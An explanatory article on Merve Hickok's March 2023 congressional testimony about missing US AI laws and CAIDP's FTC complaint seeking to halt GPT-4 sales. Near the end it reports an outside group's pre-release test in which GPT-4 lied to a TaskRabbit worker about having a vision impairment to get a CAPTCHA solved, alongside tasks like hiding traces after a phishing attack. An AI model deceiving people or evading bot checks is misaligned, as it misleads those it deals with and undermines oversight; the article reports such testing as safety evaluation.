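# Merve Hickok's March 2023 Testimony to Congress on AI Rules, and the CAIDP Complaint Against OpenAI

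## The hearing, the witness and US AI policy in March 2023

On 8 March 2023 Merve Hickok told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the country was not ready for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Hickok, chair and research director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a small nonprofit in Washington, was testifying at a hearing titled "Advances in AI: Are We Ready for a Tech ..." She said the United States lacked the laws, public education and government expertise to manage the changes under way. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT little more than three months earlier, and the subcommittee's chair had used it to write her opening statement. The testimony still draws attention largely because CAIDP asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, on 30 March to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of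 its GPT models.

### The subcommittee and its witnesses

The Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation was part of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, which oversees the workings of the federal government. Republicans had taken control of the House in January, so Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, chaired the subcommittee. Gerald Connolly of Virginia was the ranking member, the senior Democrat. According to the committee's official transcript, *Advances in AI* (2023), thirteen of the fourteen members attended and the session lasted a little over an hour and a half. It was the subcommittee's first hearing of the new Congress. The members had no bill to consider, and Connolly spoke only of legislation that he and Mace might want to develop later.

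Four witnesses testified under oath, each with five minutes for an opening statement. Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive who chaired a nonprofit called the Special Competitive Studies Project, talked mostly about competition with China. Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, focused on how many AI products would come to depend on a few companies' models, and Scott Crowder of IBM focused on quantum computing. Hickok spoke last. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability labelled her a "Minority Witness" on its website (*Advances in AI*, 2023), meaning that the Democrats, who did not control the chamber, had invited her. The party division also showed in the questioning. The only members who called on her by name, Stephen Lynch and Jimmy Gomez, were Democrats, although a Republican, Tim Burchett, let Lynch run over time so that she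 could answer. After the hearing, Mace sent written questions to the other three witnesses, and only Connolly sent any to Hickok.

Mace had opened the hearing with general remarks on generative models, AI that produces text, images, video and music. They included a call for "a clear legal framework to hold companies accountable". She then disclosed that ChatGPT had written every word up to that point, which she believed was a first for a congressional hearing. The call for a legal framework is therefore poor evidence of what Mace herself wanted. Her closing remarks are better evidence. In them, she doubted that anyone was ready for what would happen in a very short time, and gave the example of AI programming AI within five years. CAIDP, on its web page about the hearing, took this as agreement with Hickok, but the agreement was only partial, since Mace did not mention missing laws.

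Connolly came closer to Hickok's position. In his closing remarks, he named her and Mądry and concluded that there had to be guidelines, and that Congress might learn something from the Europeans about which ones to adopt or avoid. But he doubted that regulation would come quickly, given Congress's long reluctance to regulate social media. He had said earlier in the session, "I wouldn't bet the farm on any kind of rapid regulatory regime".

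Hickok's hearing was the first on AI in the House during that Congress, but Mace conceded that the Senate had beaten the House by four hours. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee had opened a hearing on the risks and opportunities of AI at 10 o'clock that morning. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists three witnesses: Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had recently worked at the White House. Lynch recalled chairing another House subcommittee that had heard from Schmidt on AI after a national commission on AI and security reported in March 2021.

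### Hickok and CAIDP

Hickok came to AI policy from corporate recruitment. In *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hickok (2023) told the subcommittee that she had been a senior leader at Bank of America Merrill Lynch, responsible for recruitment technology internationally. She wrote that such software can bring people into work but can also reject candidates for reasons unrelated to the job or their abilities. She left the corporate world to work on that problem, and came to see the same pattern in loan applications, mortgage valuations, health services and tenant screening. She also founded AIethicist.org, a site on AI ethics.

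CAIDP trains people in AI policy, advises governments and international bodies, and campaigns. Hickok said in a Carnegie Council podcast interview, *Ways to Influence AI Policy and Governance* (2023), that people from more than 60 countries had completed its semester-long training clinics. Its main publication, *AI and Democratic Values*, is an index that compares the AI policies and practices of 75 countries. It scores each country on twelve measures, including whether the country has endorsed international AI principles and whether it has an independent agency to carry out its policies, and then sorts the countries into five tiers. In the April 2023 edition, Canada, Germany and South Korea were at the top and the United States was in the middle. Hickok said those three ranked highly because they had put into practice what they had signed up to.

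Marc Rotenberg, who founded CAIDP, is a lawyer and former programmer who has worked in technology policy for about forty years. He had previously filed complaints with the FTC about Google and Facebook, successfully by his own account. He had also helped draft the OECD AI Principles as an expert. The index uses them as one of its standards, so when CAIDP measures a government or company against them, it is applying a standard its own founder helped write.

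Rotenberg's and Hickok's titles at CAIDP changed during 2023. On 3 March CAIDP (2023) sent a statement to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House. Rotenberg signed it as president and Hickok as research director. At the hearing five days later, Hickok was chair and research director. CAIDP's complaint to the FTC, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), lists Rotenberg as general counsel and Hickok again as research director. A press statement of 10 July, which CAIDP reproduces on its web page about the case, *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), lists Rotenberg as executive director, and by 27 July the Carnegie Council was introducing Hickok as president. She therefore became president between 3 March and 27 July 2023. Descriptions of her as president, such as the one in Lawfare's *Merve Hickok*, fit the later period and not the day of the testimony.

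### What could bind a company

In a letter published in *The New York Times* two days before the hearing, Hickok and Rotenberg argued that lawmakers' main task was to put safeguards in place rather than to learn about the technology. Their reasons, given in a 3 March statement to the advisory committee, were that the United States had no unified national policy on AI, no legal framework to put safeguards into effect and no federal agency to protect privacy. In a January newspaper article, Joe Biden had asked both parties to pass legislation holding technology companies accountable for their algorithms, but Congress had not yet done so.

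The United States did have many principles for AI. A binding rule here means a requirement in a statute or regulation that an authority can enforce. Principles, guidance and voluntary pledges can influence companies, but disregarding them does not itself break the law. Suppose that an online lender's software turns down an applicant and nobody will say why. The applicant wants accountability, which means being able to trace the decision to an organisation and hold that organisation answerable for it. Hickok's written testimony cited four texts relevant to such a case, but none of them gave an authority power over the lender.

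The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries that promotes economic cooperation, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. The United States, a member, endorsed them, as did the G20 group of large economies. The principles apply to governments and to "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate AI. Under the principles, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome, with the help of plain information about the factors and logic behind it. CAIDP's *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023) quotes the accountability clause, which states that AI actors "should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems". These are recommendations, not requirements, and the principles created no regulator or penalty. Rotenberg told the Carnegie Council that OECD frameworks were "not regulatory" but "principle-based". He thought this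 one was more limited than it needed to be, because the OECD had been reluctant to consider banning certain AI technologies.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. Hickok said almost two hundred countries supported it, though the United States was not then a member of UNESCO. Rotenberg considered it the most comprehensive approach to AI ethics with global support. The recommendation is addressed to states, so a lender would owe a loan applicant something under it only if the lender's government turned the text into law. CAIDP's advice to governments distinguished the recommendation from binding law, with separate entries for carrying out the UNESCO recommendation and establishing a "legally binding convention for AI".

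Executive Order 13960, which Donald Trump signed on 3 December 2020, governed how federal agencies use AI. Under the order, the systems they use should be lawful, accurate, safe, understandable and accountable, among other things, and agencies should monitor them regularly. The order did not apply to private companies such as lenders or OpenAI, and the government was slow to carry it out. Trump had directed the Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates policy across the agencies, to post a roadmap for its guidance on AI by June 2021. Twenty-one months after that deadline, CAIDP was still asking the office to move ahead with a "very delayed rulemaking". Agencies might have applied the order's standards to private firms through their contracts, but Hickok complained in her written testimony that the government did not demand accountability from its contractors.

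The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was the closest match for the lender's situation. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published it in October 2022, and Venkatasubramanian (2023), in *Hearing on AI*, told senators he had taken part in the process that produced it. Its five principles are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to the automated system. It is meant for anyone who designs or deploys such systems, including companies. Under the Blueprint, the applicant should get an explanation and a person to appeal to, and the notice should identify both the organisation that designed each part of the system and the one that uses it. These provisions were advisory, and in April 2023 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency described the Blueprint as a framework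 to "guide" design and deployment. It called a companion document, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a "voluntary tool".

Supporters of the Blueprint knew that it was not legally binding. On 3 March, CAIDP, which had called it possibly the most significant AI policy initiative in the country, asked the advisory committee to recommend "legislative implementation". In August the Center for American Progress (2023), a think tank close to the Democrats, was still urging the White House to make it binding law. The prepared text of Connolly's *Opening Statement* (2023) praised the Blueprint in one sentence, which he left out when he spoke.

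Older statutes applied to the lender whether a loan officer or a piece of software made the decision. The FTC had told businesses in 2021 that it enforced three laws important to developers and users of AI: Section 5 of the FTC Act, on unfair or deceptive practices, and two statutes on credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Other laws against discrimination covered employment, housing, education and travel. A loan applicant could therefore look to rules written for lending, but someone with a grievance against a general-purpose chatbot, which might give medical advice or write a cover letter, had no laws written for that product and had to rely on the statutes that apply to commerce in general.

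The FTC enforces the most general of these, with authority over most businesses that sell to the American public. A country without an AI statute might turn to such an agency because it can act on how a company treats its customers, whatever the technology, without waiting for a new law. In late April 2023 the FTC and three other federal bodies, responsible for consumer finance, equal employment and civil rights, issued a joint statement committing to use their existing legal powers against harms from AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023).

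## What Hickok told the subcommittee

Hickok wanted a law because she believed no company could be held accountable for a decision that nobody could explain. She argued this in a written statement and a five-minute speech, and most fully when she answered a question from Gomez near the end of the hearing. The problem she described predated ChatGPT, and most of her examples involved software that screens people for jobs, credit or housing.

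### From an unexplained rejection to a duty on the designer

Hickok's first claim was that companies using AI systems know as little about the basis for a decision as the people it affects. In her written statement, she called such systems "opaque and unprovable." If a company's screening software rejects a job applicant, for example, the applicant cannot find out whether the reason was a missing qualification or a gap in employment caused by illness, and the recruiter may not know either.

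Her second claim, made to Gomez, was that it is often impossible to reproduce the decision by putting the same application through the same version of the software and getting the same result. An applicant therefore cannot trace the rejection back and hold the company liable. She concluded that guardrails have to be in place from the start, when developers choose the data and design the system. If they don't make the system traceable then, the applicant can hardly do so after being rejected.

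She also expected these systems to become connected, so that one system's mistake would become another's input. The rejected applicant might have no salary to show a lender, whose software might then refuse a loan, and a tenant-screening program might count that refusal against the same person. Hickok feared this would "completely lock people out of resources and opportunities". She was forecasting and gave no example of this happening.

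A similar danger can arise even when the systems are not connected. Mądry (2023) pointed out in *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* that very few companies can afford to build a large base model such as GPT, which means many hiring tools will be built on the same one. If that model is biased against graduates of a particular high school, the tools will probably be biased too, and those graduates will struggle to find work anywhere.

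The step from opacity to liability is the weakest in Hickok's argument. Mądry imagined the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, finding a company's AI-powered hiring policy discriminatory. An agency can sometimes establish this by comparing how many people from different groups were hired, without knowing how the software works. Opacity makes a case harder to prove, especially for one applicant acting alone, but the discrimination laws still apply. Mądry considered it unsettled who should take the blame and fix the problem: the employer, the seller of the hiring tool, whoever assembled its data, or the developer of the base model. He warned that a system could fail even if everyone in the chain had met their duty of care. Hickok spoke of keeping "organizations and the users accountable" but did not say how to divide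 responsibility between them.

Some laws require a decision-maker to give reasons. Mądry thought it would be misguided for a company to comply by asking a conversational AI system to explain its decision, because the answer would sound convincing whether or not it described how the system had reached that decision. A transparency law would therefore have to define an adequate explanation, and Hickok did not propose a definition.

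Hickok gave sources for only some of her evidence that AI systems were already doing harm. She listed, without sources, hiring algorithms that disadvantage disabled people, health predictions that are less accurate for black and brown patients, women offered less credit than men with the same assets, innocent people arrested because of facial recognition, and a smart assistant that told a child to touch an electrical socket with a penny. She cited research on deepfakes, including a Lancaster University study in which people found synthetic faces more trustworthy than real ones.

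### What she asked for

The transcript published by the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability shows that Hickok's written requests differed from those she made aloud.

| Subject | Written statement | Five-minute speech |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | More of them, with people wrongly identified by facial recognition or denied credit and jobs, and with technical experts | More of them, with the public and people affected |
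| Federal agencies' use of AI | The White House budget office should move ahead with its delayed rules | The same |
| Legislation | Rules to protect values and rights, and a law to promote algorithmic transparency and limit bias | A law now, with no contents given |
| Company accountability | Congress should hold technology companies accountable for their actions | Mentioned only as something Biden had called for |
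| New agency | Representative Ted Lieu's proposal would be "a good starting point" | Not mentioned |
| Algorithmic Safety Bureau | Mentioned as an idea of experts whom Congress should hear | Not mentioned |
| Workforce | Lack of expertise in government named as a problem | Build expertise in government and teach the wider workforce about benefits and risks |
| Research | Complaint that recipients of public research money face no demand for accountability | Spread research capacity beyond a handful of companies, campuses and labs, and make trustworthy AI part of the agenda |

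Hickok's speech left out most of the legal detail in her written statement. She still urged Congress to legislate, but without the references to transparency and bias that had made her written request more specific. She wrote that Congress should hear from technical experts who had urged the creation of an Algorithmic Safety Bureau, so the bureau was not quite her own proposal. However, the broadcaster NTD listed it among her prescriptions in a report that CAIDP excerpts on its page about the hearing.

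Lynch asked how to train more technologists, and Schmidt suggested finding talented children early. When Lynch gave Hickok a chance to speak, she returned to workforce and research. She said the best researchers sometimes had to join one of a few companies or universities to work on what interested them, and that the government could attract some of them by building its own research capacity. She also wanted to extend AI education to consumers and to other professions, including law, sociology and anthropology. These proposals had little to do with making companies liable, though an agency would have trouble enforcing any law about AI software without staff who understood it.

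Even Hickok's written statement left out most of the details a law would need. She did not say whether a company should be transparent to the rejected applicant, to a regulator or to the public. She asked that systems be replicable but did not ask that companies keep the records needed to replicate them. She said Lieu's agency would "assess" the issues but did not say it would enforce rules, and she mentioned no fines or right to sue. Some of these omissions are to be expected in a short statement at an exploratory hearing. Connolly sent her written questions afterwards, which might have drawn out more, but the official transcript lists the questions without printing them or her answers.

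Hickok did not use the word "binding" in her written statement or speech, but it fairly describes the legislation she sought, since a law meant to hold companies accountable has to be enforceable. The word does not fit everything on her list. Hearings and training impose no legal obligations, and the budget office's rules would have applied to federal agencies rather than to companies such as the applicant's prospective employer.

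Hickok did not name OpenAI or ChatGPT, although Mace, Schmidt and Mądry all talked about ChatGPT, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican member, mentioned Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Hickok's written statement had a sentence on the "profound questions" raised by selling large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, and a short passage on the misuse of generative systems. She did not ask Congress to stop or delay any product. Three weeks later, CAIDP asked a different body to halt GPT.

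Gomez recalled a test in which facial recognition software matched about 28 members of Congress with people who had committed crimes, then asked Hickok whether it was too late for guardrails. "It is not at all," she said, adding that her law students had asked the same thing the week before.

### What Americans had told Pew

Hickok cited a Pew Research Center survey to show that the public wanted action. She wrote that Americans say they are "more concerned than excited" about the growing use of AI in daily life. Her own footnote undercut this claim by quoting Pew's finding that 45% were equally concerned and excited. Another 37% were more concerned than excited, and 18% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022). The more concerned group outnumbered the more excited group by about two to one, but it was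 still a minority of Americans.

She also wrote that their concerns were mainly about AI making important decisions about their lives and knowing their behaviour. When Pew asked the more worried group to explain why in their own words, 19% mentioned job losses and 16% mentioned privacy, surveillance or hacking. Pew asked about AI making life decisions in a separate question on six possible uses of AI, and only 9% were excited by that idea.

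Hickok combined the two claims in her speech, which made them more accurate. According to the transcript, she said Americans were more concerned than excited "by AI making important life decisions about them, knowing their behavior". Pew found that majorities were concerned about both. AI making life decisions concerned 63% of adults under 30 and 82% of those aged 65 or over. Pew also found that more people opposed than supported letting algorithms make the final decision on which job applicants reach the next round of interviews. Hickok did not cite this result, although it was the one closest to her argument.

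The survey she used was 16 months old and predated ChatGPT by a year. Pew questioned 10,260 adults between 1 and 7 November 2021, according to Strategic Finance's *The Gradual Acceptance of AI*. Public opinion then moved closer to her description. In 2023 Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority since it began asking. The figure was 52% again in June 2026, when 37% were equally concerned and excited and 9% were more excited, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

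### Where the other witnesses stood

Schmidt disagreed with Hickok mainly about when government should step in. When Mace asked how to make AI safe without stifling innovation, he answered that American scientists, companies and government should invent the future, and Congress could then "work on the edges where you have misuse". Hickok had written that waiting until harms emerged might be too late. Schmidt's approach does less damage if the harms are easy to see and reverse. It is harder to defend in the case of the rejected applicant, because the harm is invisible and somebody else has the job by the time anyone notices.

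Schmidt (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, supported some obligations for platforms. He said they should be able to establish the origin of the content they publish, should know who is behind each account, and should publish their algorithms for promoting content and be held to them. These duties were more specific than anything Hickok requested, but they suited social media better than hiring, and he did not name an enforcer either.

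Schmidt made the sharpest remark against regulation after Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, complained about Europeans lecturing Americans on technology. Schmidt gave what he called his cynical answer, that "Europe is going to lead in regulation and, therefore, not lead in anything else". Hickok had taken nearly the opposite view in writing. She expected Europe, as a first mover, to set the rules for AI companies worldwide, and noted that China was also regulating aggressively while aiming to lead the field by 2030. Khanna's evidence was that Europe had no Google, Apple or Tesla. But those companies had grown large before the European Union proposed its AI law in 2021, so Europe's lack of them is weak evidence about the effect of regulating AI.

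Mądry's position was closer to Hickok's. He told Connolly he strongly believed in regulation, but he feared that rushed rules would be premature and might still be too slow for the technology. He said government should begin by asking companies what they were building, what goals they had given their algorithms and how anyone would know whether the algorithms met them. MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress* described these questions as a precursor to regulation. They appealed partly because Congress could start asking them at once. When Connolly doubted that rules would come quickly, Mądry said this was exactly his worry. He did not say what would happen if a company declined to answer. A transparency law like the one Hickok wanted could have required an answer, so the two proposals might have worked better together than alone.

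Crowder said each company should appoint a senior official for AI ethics and set up an ethics board, as IBM had done, and should follow best practices for reducing bias. Such a board might catch a faulty hiring tool before it rejected anyone, but it would give applicants no rights, and the company could close it at any time. Crowder also saw a need for "an appropriate regulatory environment" that supported the adoption of trustworthy AI, but he did not specify what it should include.

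Connolly closed by calling for guidelines, partly in reply to Schmidt, who had dismissed the Europeans as regulators rather than innovators. Connolly allowed that Schmidt might be right about them. Earlier, he had remarked that, listening to Hickok, the potential of AI was "actually really positive".

ChatGPT produced the words closest to Hickok's own demand. They were the mention of a legal framework in Mace's opening statement and a mock speech that Schmidt had ChatGPT write for his written testimony. The speech called for transparency, accountability and "appropriate regulation and oversight". If a chatbot could produce these phrases on request, they were already common, and agreeing with them did not commit anyone to a particular law.

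### Press and committee accounts

Some news reports overstated how much the witnesses agreed. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that they unanimously thought guardrails necessary before AI came into wide use. Hickok came closest to that view by insisting on safeguards from the design stage. Schmidt wanted to deal with misuse as it appeared, and Mądry had opened by saying that wide adoption was already happening. Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech* described Mądry as pressing the government to regulate AI companies but left out his warning about rushing. Its account of Hickok was accurate but short. It covered the missing guardrails, the request for more hearings and the budget office's rules, but not her call for legislation.

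The Republican majority left Hickok out of the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), published the next day. It quotes Mądry on the spread of AI, Crowder on quantum computing and Schmidt on beating China. The only members it quotes are Republicans, so Hickok was probably left out more because of who had invited her than because of anything she said.

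## The complaint asking the FTC to halt GPT releases

OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, on 14 March 2023, six days after Hickok testified. Paying subscribers could use it through ChatGPT Plus, and developers could build it into their own products, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI ethics group asks FTC to investigate OpenAI* (2023).

On 20 March, Hickok and Rotenberg wrote to supporters that CAIDP would file a complaint with the FTC that week. In the letter, which CAIDP (2023) published on its case page, they said generative systems "fabricate and hallucinate" and criticised OpenAI for giving little information about GPT-4's training data. They wanted a moratorium on further commercial versions of GPT until safeguards were in place. They also repeated Hickok's request for laws on algorithmic transparency and bias, and proposed a national commission on AI's effects on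 American society. CAIDP asked supporters to send expert opinions and examples of GPT violating specific FTC guidelines, but said it could not use general policy arguments.

CAIDP filed the complaint on 30 March, a day after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published a much more famous open letter. Rotenberg signed that letter too. CAIDP had announced its plan nine days earlier, so the complaint was not a response to the letter, but many people connected the two.

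The open letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, as Fortune (2023) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the pause did not cover systems already on the market. CAIDP instead wanted to halt commercial deployment. OpenAI could therefore have followed the open letter while still selling GPT-4, or obeyed the order CAIDP wanted while training a more powerful model.

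CAIDP blurred the difference between deploying models and training them. It described the open letter as a call to suspend "the further deployment of LLMs [large language models], such as GPT-4" and said this was "precisely the focus" of its complaint. In the next paragraph, it quoted the letter's request, which was about training. Gizmodo's *AI Ethics Group Says ChatGPT Violates FTC Rules, Calls for Investigation* made the opposite mistake, reporting that CAIDP wanted to halt the development of future models.

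### The evidence and where it came from

The complaint is 46 pages long and has six signers, including Hickok and Rotenberg. CAIDP argued that the FTC had jurisdiction because OpenAI called its models "products" and published prices for them. Much of the complaint's evidence of harm came from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which OpenAI attached to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks and the safety work done before release.

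| Harm | What CAIDP took from OpenAI's documents | Examples of its other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | GPT-4 can reproduce demeaning stereotypes of marginalised groups | Research on models trained on uncurated web data |
| Children's safety | The system card has no details of safety checks for children | A senator's letter about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, which helped a supposed 13-year-old lie to her parents |
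| Cybersecurity | GPT-4 may lower the cost of some steps in a cyberattack | Warnings from Europol, the European police agency, about online fraud |
| Deception | GPT-4 makes up facts, often more convincingly than earlier models | Criticism of the exam results OpenAI had published |
| Privacy | GPT-4 could help identify private individuals when combined with outside data | A fault that showed ChatGPT users other people's chat histories |
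| Transparency | The technical report gives no details of GPT-4's size, training data or training method | Researchers who said they could not predict harms without these details |
| Public safety | Powerful models can develop risky new abilities, and competition can lower safety standards | Microsoft's dismissal of its ethics and society team |

OpenAI's admissions were useful to CAIDP because OpenAI could hardly dispute them. But they mostly described what GPT-4 might do, and OpenAI often based them on an early version with few safeguards rather than the version it sold. CAIDP also left out some reassuring findings. It quoted OpenAI on the falling cost of cyberattacks but dropped the first half of the sentence, where OpenAI described GPT-4's abilities in this area as "not vastly superior" to those of earlier models. It quoted a warning about models that seek power, but not the finding that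 early versions of GPT-4 were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources.

Some of the evidence concerned products other than GPT-4. CAIDP wrote that OpenAI gathers companies' trade secrets "through GPT-4", but its example was an Amazon lawyer's warning to staff about ChatGPT, given before GPT-4 came out. The privacy section discussed the European Union's data protection law at length, though the FTC does not enforce it. CAIDP also claimed that OpenAI seemed "entirely unaware" of this law, even though it had quoted a clause about the law from OpenAI's terms of use two paragraphs earlier. The exposed chat histories were stronger evidence, because the fault had affected real users.

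Paragraph 129 quotes Hickok's testimony that the country was not ready for advanced AI, so she was in effect citing herself. CAIDP placed the testimony among statements by others who wanted slower deployment or more regulation, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The testimony helped explain why CAIDP wanted the FTC to act, but it was irrelevant to whether OpenAI had broken the law.

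### The six remedies

CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and find that the commercial release of GPT-4 violated Section 5 of the FTC Act. In paragraph 168 it asked the agency to:

1. halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI
2. require independent assessment of GPT products before future deployment
3. require OpenAI to comply with the FTC's AI guidance before further deployment
4. require independent assessment throughout the life of GPT systems
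5. set up a public system for reporting incidents involving GPT-4, like the one for consumer fraud
6. begin making rules to set baseline standards for generative AI products

In a final clause, CAIDP asked for any other relief the FTC thought necessary. Only the sixth remedy would have created binding rules for the whole market. The halt, the assessments and the compliance requirement would have applied to OpenAI alone, leaving Google free to sell its own chatbot. CAIDP did not say who would assess GPT, what access they would need or what result would allow sales to resume. It also did not say whether "further" deployment included continued service to existing subscribers.

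The FTC could not have granted these requests quickly. O'Melveny, a large law firm, doubted in *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023) that the agency had authority to grant all of them. To stop a company's conduct, the FTC has to seek an injunction in federal court or bring an administrative case that the company can appeal. Before doing either, it needs reason to believe that the company is violating the law, which would probably require an investigation. It can open one and use civil investigative demands to compel the company to provide documents and answers. To make rules, it has to show that the practice is prevalent, invite comments and offer an informal hearing. O'Melveny concluded that the complaint was unlikely to pause GPT soon.

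CAIDP pointed to a strong remedy the FTC had already obtained. In a 2021 settlement, the agency made a photo app's developer, which had allegedly deceived people about facial recognition, delete models as well as users' photos. That case began with a specific alleged deception, and CAIDP likewise had to identify one in the sale of GPT-4.

### A false answer under Section 5

A practice is deceptive under Section 5 if it involves a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. CAIDP set out both tests but did not work through them.

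Suppose a ChatGPT Plus subscriber asks whether withdrawing money early from a retirement account carries a penalty. GPT-4 confidently and wrongly answers that it doesn't. The subscriber withdraws the money and loses several thousand dollars.

The answer was material, since the subscriber acted on it. It is harder to say what OpenAI did that was deceptive. CAIDP wanted the FTC to treat false outputs themselves as deception, and quoted a DeepMind paper that used the word for language models that give users false beliefs. The legal definition helps CAIDP because it does not mention intent, and nobody at OpenAI meant to mislead the subscriber. But the FTC is more used to cases where a company makes false claims about its product. In February 2023, the agency had described false or unsupported claims about how well AI products work as its "bread and butter".

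OpenAI had warned that GPT-4 "is not fully reliable" and urged great care where the stakes were high. Its usage policies also prohibited tailored financial advice unless a qualified person reviewed it. Someone who had read all this could hardly accuse OpenAI of hiding the model's unreliability. However, few subscribers are likely to read a technical report, and the system card gives reasons to doubt that warnings are enough. OpenAI wrote there that GPT-4's authoritative tone could make errors more convincing and that users might pay less attention to its hedging over time. The case would depend largely on what the subscriber saw on the screen, and CAIDP said little about that.

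CAIDP had one possible example of an exaggerated claim, OpenAI's report that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists whom CAIDP quoted, suspected that OpenAI had tested the model on questions from its training data. OpenAI said it had checked for this and found no overlap in the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought it hadn't done enough to deal with the problem. Even if they were right, the subscriber would have a stronger case if the exam results had influenced the decision to trust GPT-4.

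The first part of the unfairness test is easier to meet, because losing several thousand dollars is a substantial injury. CAIDP gave no example of anyone harmed this way by a false answer from GPT-4, but the model had been on sale for only 16 days, and the law also covers practices likely to cause injury. OpenAI could reply that the subscriber might have avoided the loss by calling the account provider. But people ask such questions because they don't know the answer, and OpenAI had acknowledged that users have trouble spotting mistakes in subjects they don't know well.

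The FTC would have to weigh losses like this one against GPT-4's value to everyone who uses it. This is the hardest step for CAIDP, which did not attempt the comparison. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5, the previous model, at avoiding false statements. A halt could therefore have left people using a chatbot that misled them more often. The FTC could more easily have defended a narrower order, such as one requiring clear warnings beside financial answers, because it would have kept most of the benefits.

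### FTC guidance and public policy

CAIDP relied heavily on FTC guidance from 2016 onwards. In a 2016 report on big data, the agency warned that a hiring algorithm that considered only applicants from top colleges might carry over bias from college admissions. In 2020 it wrote that the use of AI should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound" and foster accountability. In 2021 it advised companies to test algorithms for discrimination before using them and periodically afterwards, and to hold themselves accountable "or be ready for the FTC to do it for you".

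CAIDP claimed that GPT-4 met none of the five qualities in the FTC's 2020 guidance and called them "requirements", but guidance only explains how the FTC reads the law. The wording on independent assessment was especially mild. The FTC told companies in 2020 to consider "whether it would make sense" to use independent standards or expertise, and in 2021 to "think about ways" to embrace independence, such as publishing audits. CAIDP's third remedy would have made this advice on independence binding on OpenAI.

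CAIDP also quoted a post of 20 March 2023 in which the FTC said that "merely warning your customers about misuse" would hardly deter bad actors. CAIDP used the post to criticize OpenAI's disclaimers, which it considered an unconscionable way to avoid responsibility for known risks. The FTC's point applies more to a fraudster who uses GPT-4 to write phishing emails than to the retirement question, which didn't involve misuse.

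International principles helped even less. CAIDP argued that the OECD AI Principles, which the United States had endorsed, were an "established public policy" that should count in judging unfairness. The FTC Act lets the agency consider such policies as evidence, but not make them the primary basis for finding a practice unfair. CAIDP put this restriction in a footnote and wrote in the main text only that the FTC was "expected to consider" public policies. The OECD's call for accountability could therefore strengthen the subscriber's case, but the FTC would still have to prove an injury that met the statutory test.

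CAIDP made the same argument for the Universal Guidelines for AI, which experts and advocacy groups had launched in Brussels in 2018. The guidelines suited its case well, because under them an institution should deploy an AI system only after adequately evaluating its benefits and risks. But they were less clearly public policy, because CAIDP named no government that had endorsed them, although more than 300 experts and 70 organisations had.

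### Whether outsiders had tested GPT-4

CAIDP wrote in the first paragraph of its complaint, "No independent assessment was undertaken prior to deployment." This was wrong if "independent assessment" means evaluation by anyone other than the developer. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022, and more than 50 of them tested GPT-4 for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, chemistry, law and healthcare.

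One outside group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC connected it to a program that could run code and gave it tasks such as carrying out a phishing attack and hiding its traces on a server. In one task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. CAIDP cited a newspaper's account of the incident as evidence of deception but did not mention that it happened during an outside group's test before release.

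The testing had serious limits. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI said ARC would need to fine-tune and test that version before anyone could reliably judge its risky abilities. OpenAI chose the experts and acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. It also said that their work was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks" and that taking part did not imply support for its release plans.

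Hickok and Rotenberg had been more accurate ten days earlier, in their letter of 20 March, when they said nobody had carried out "an independent impact assessment prior to deployment". Such an assessment is broader than looking for faults in selected areas, and nothing in the system card suggests that outsiders had done one for GPT-4.

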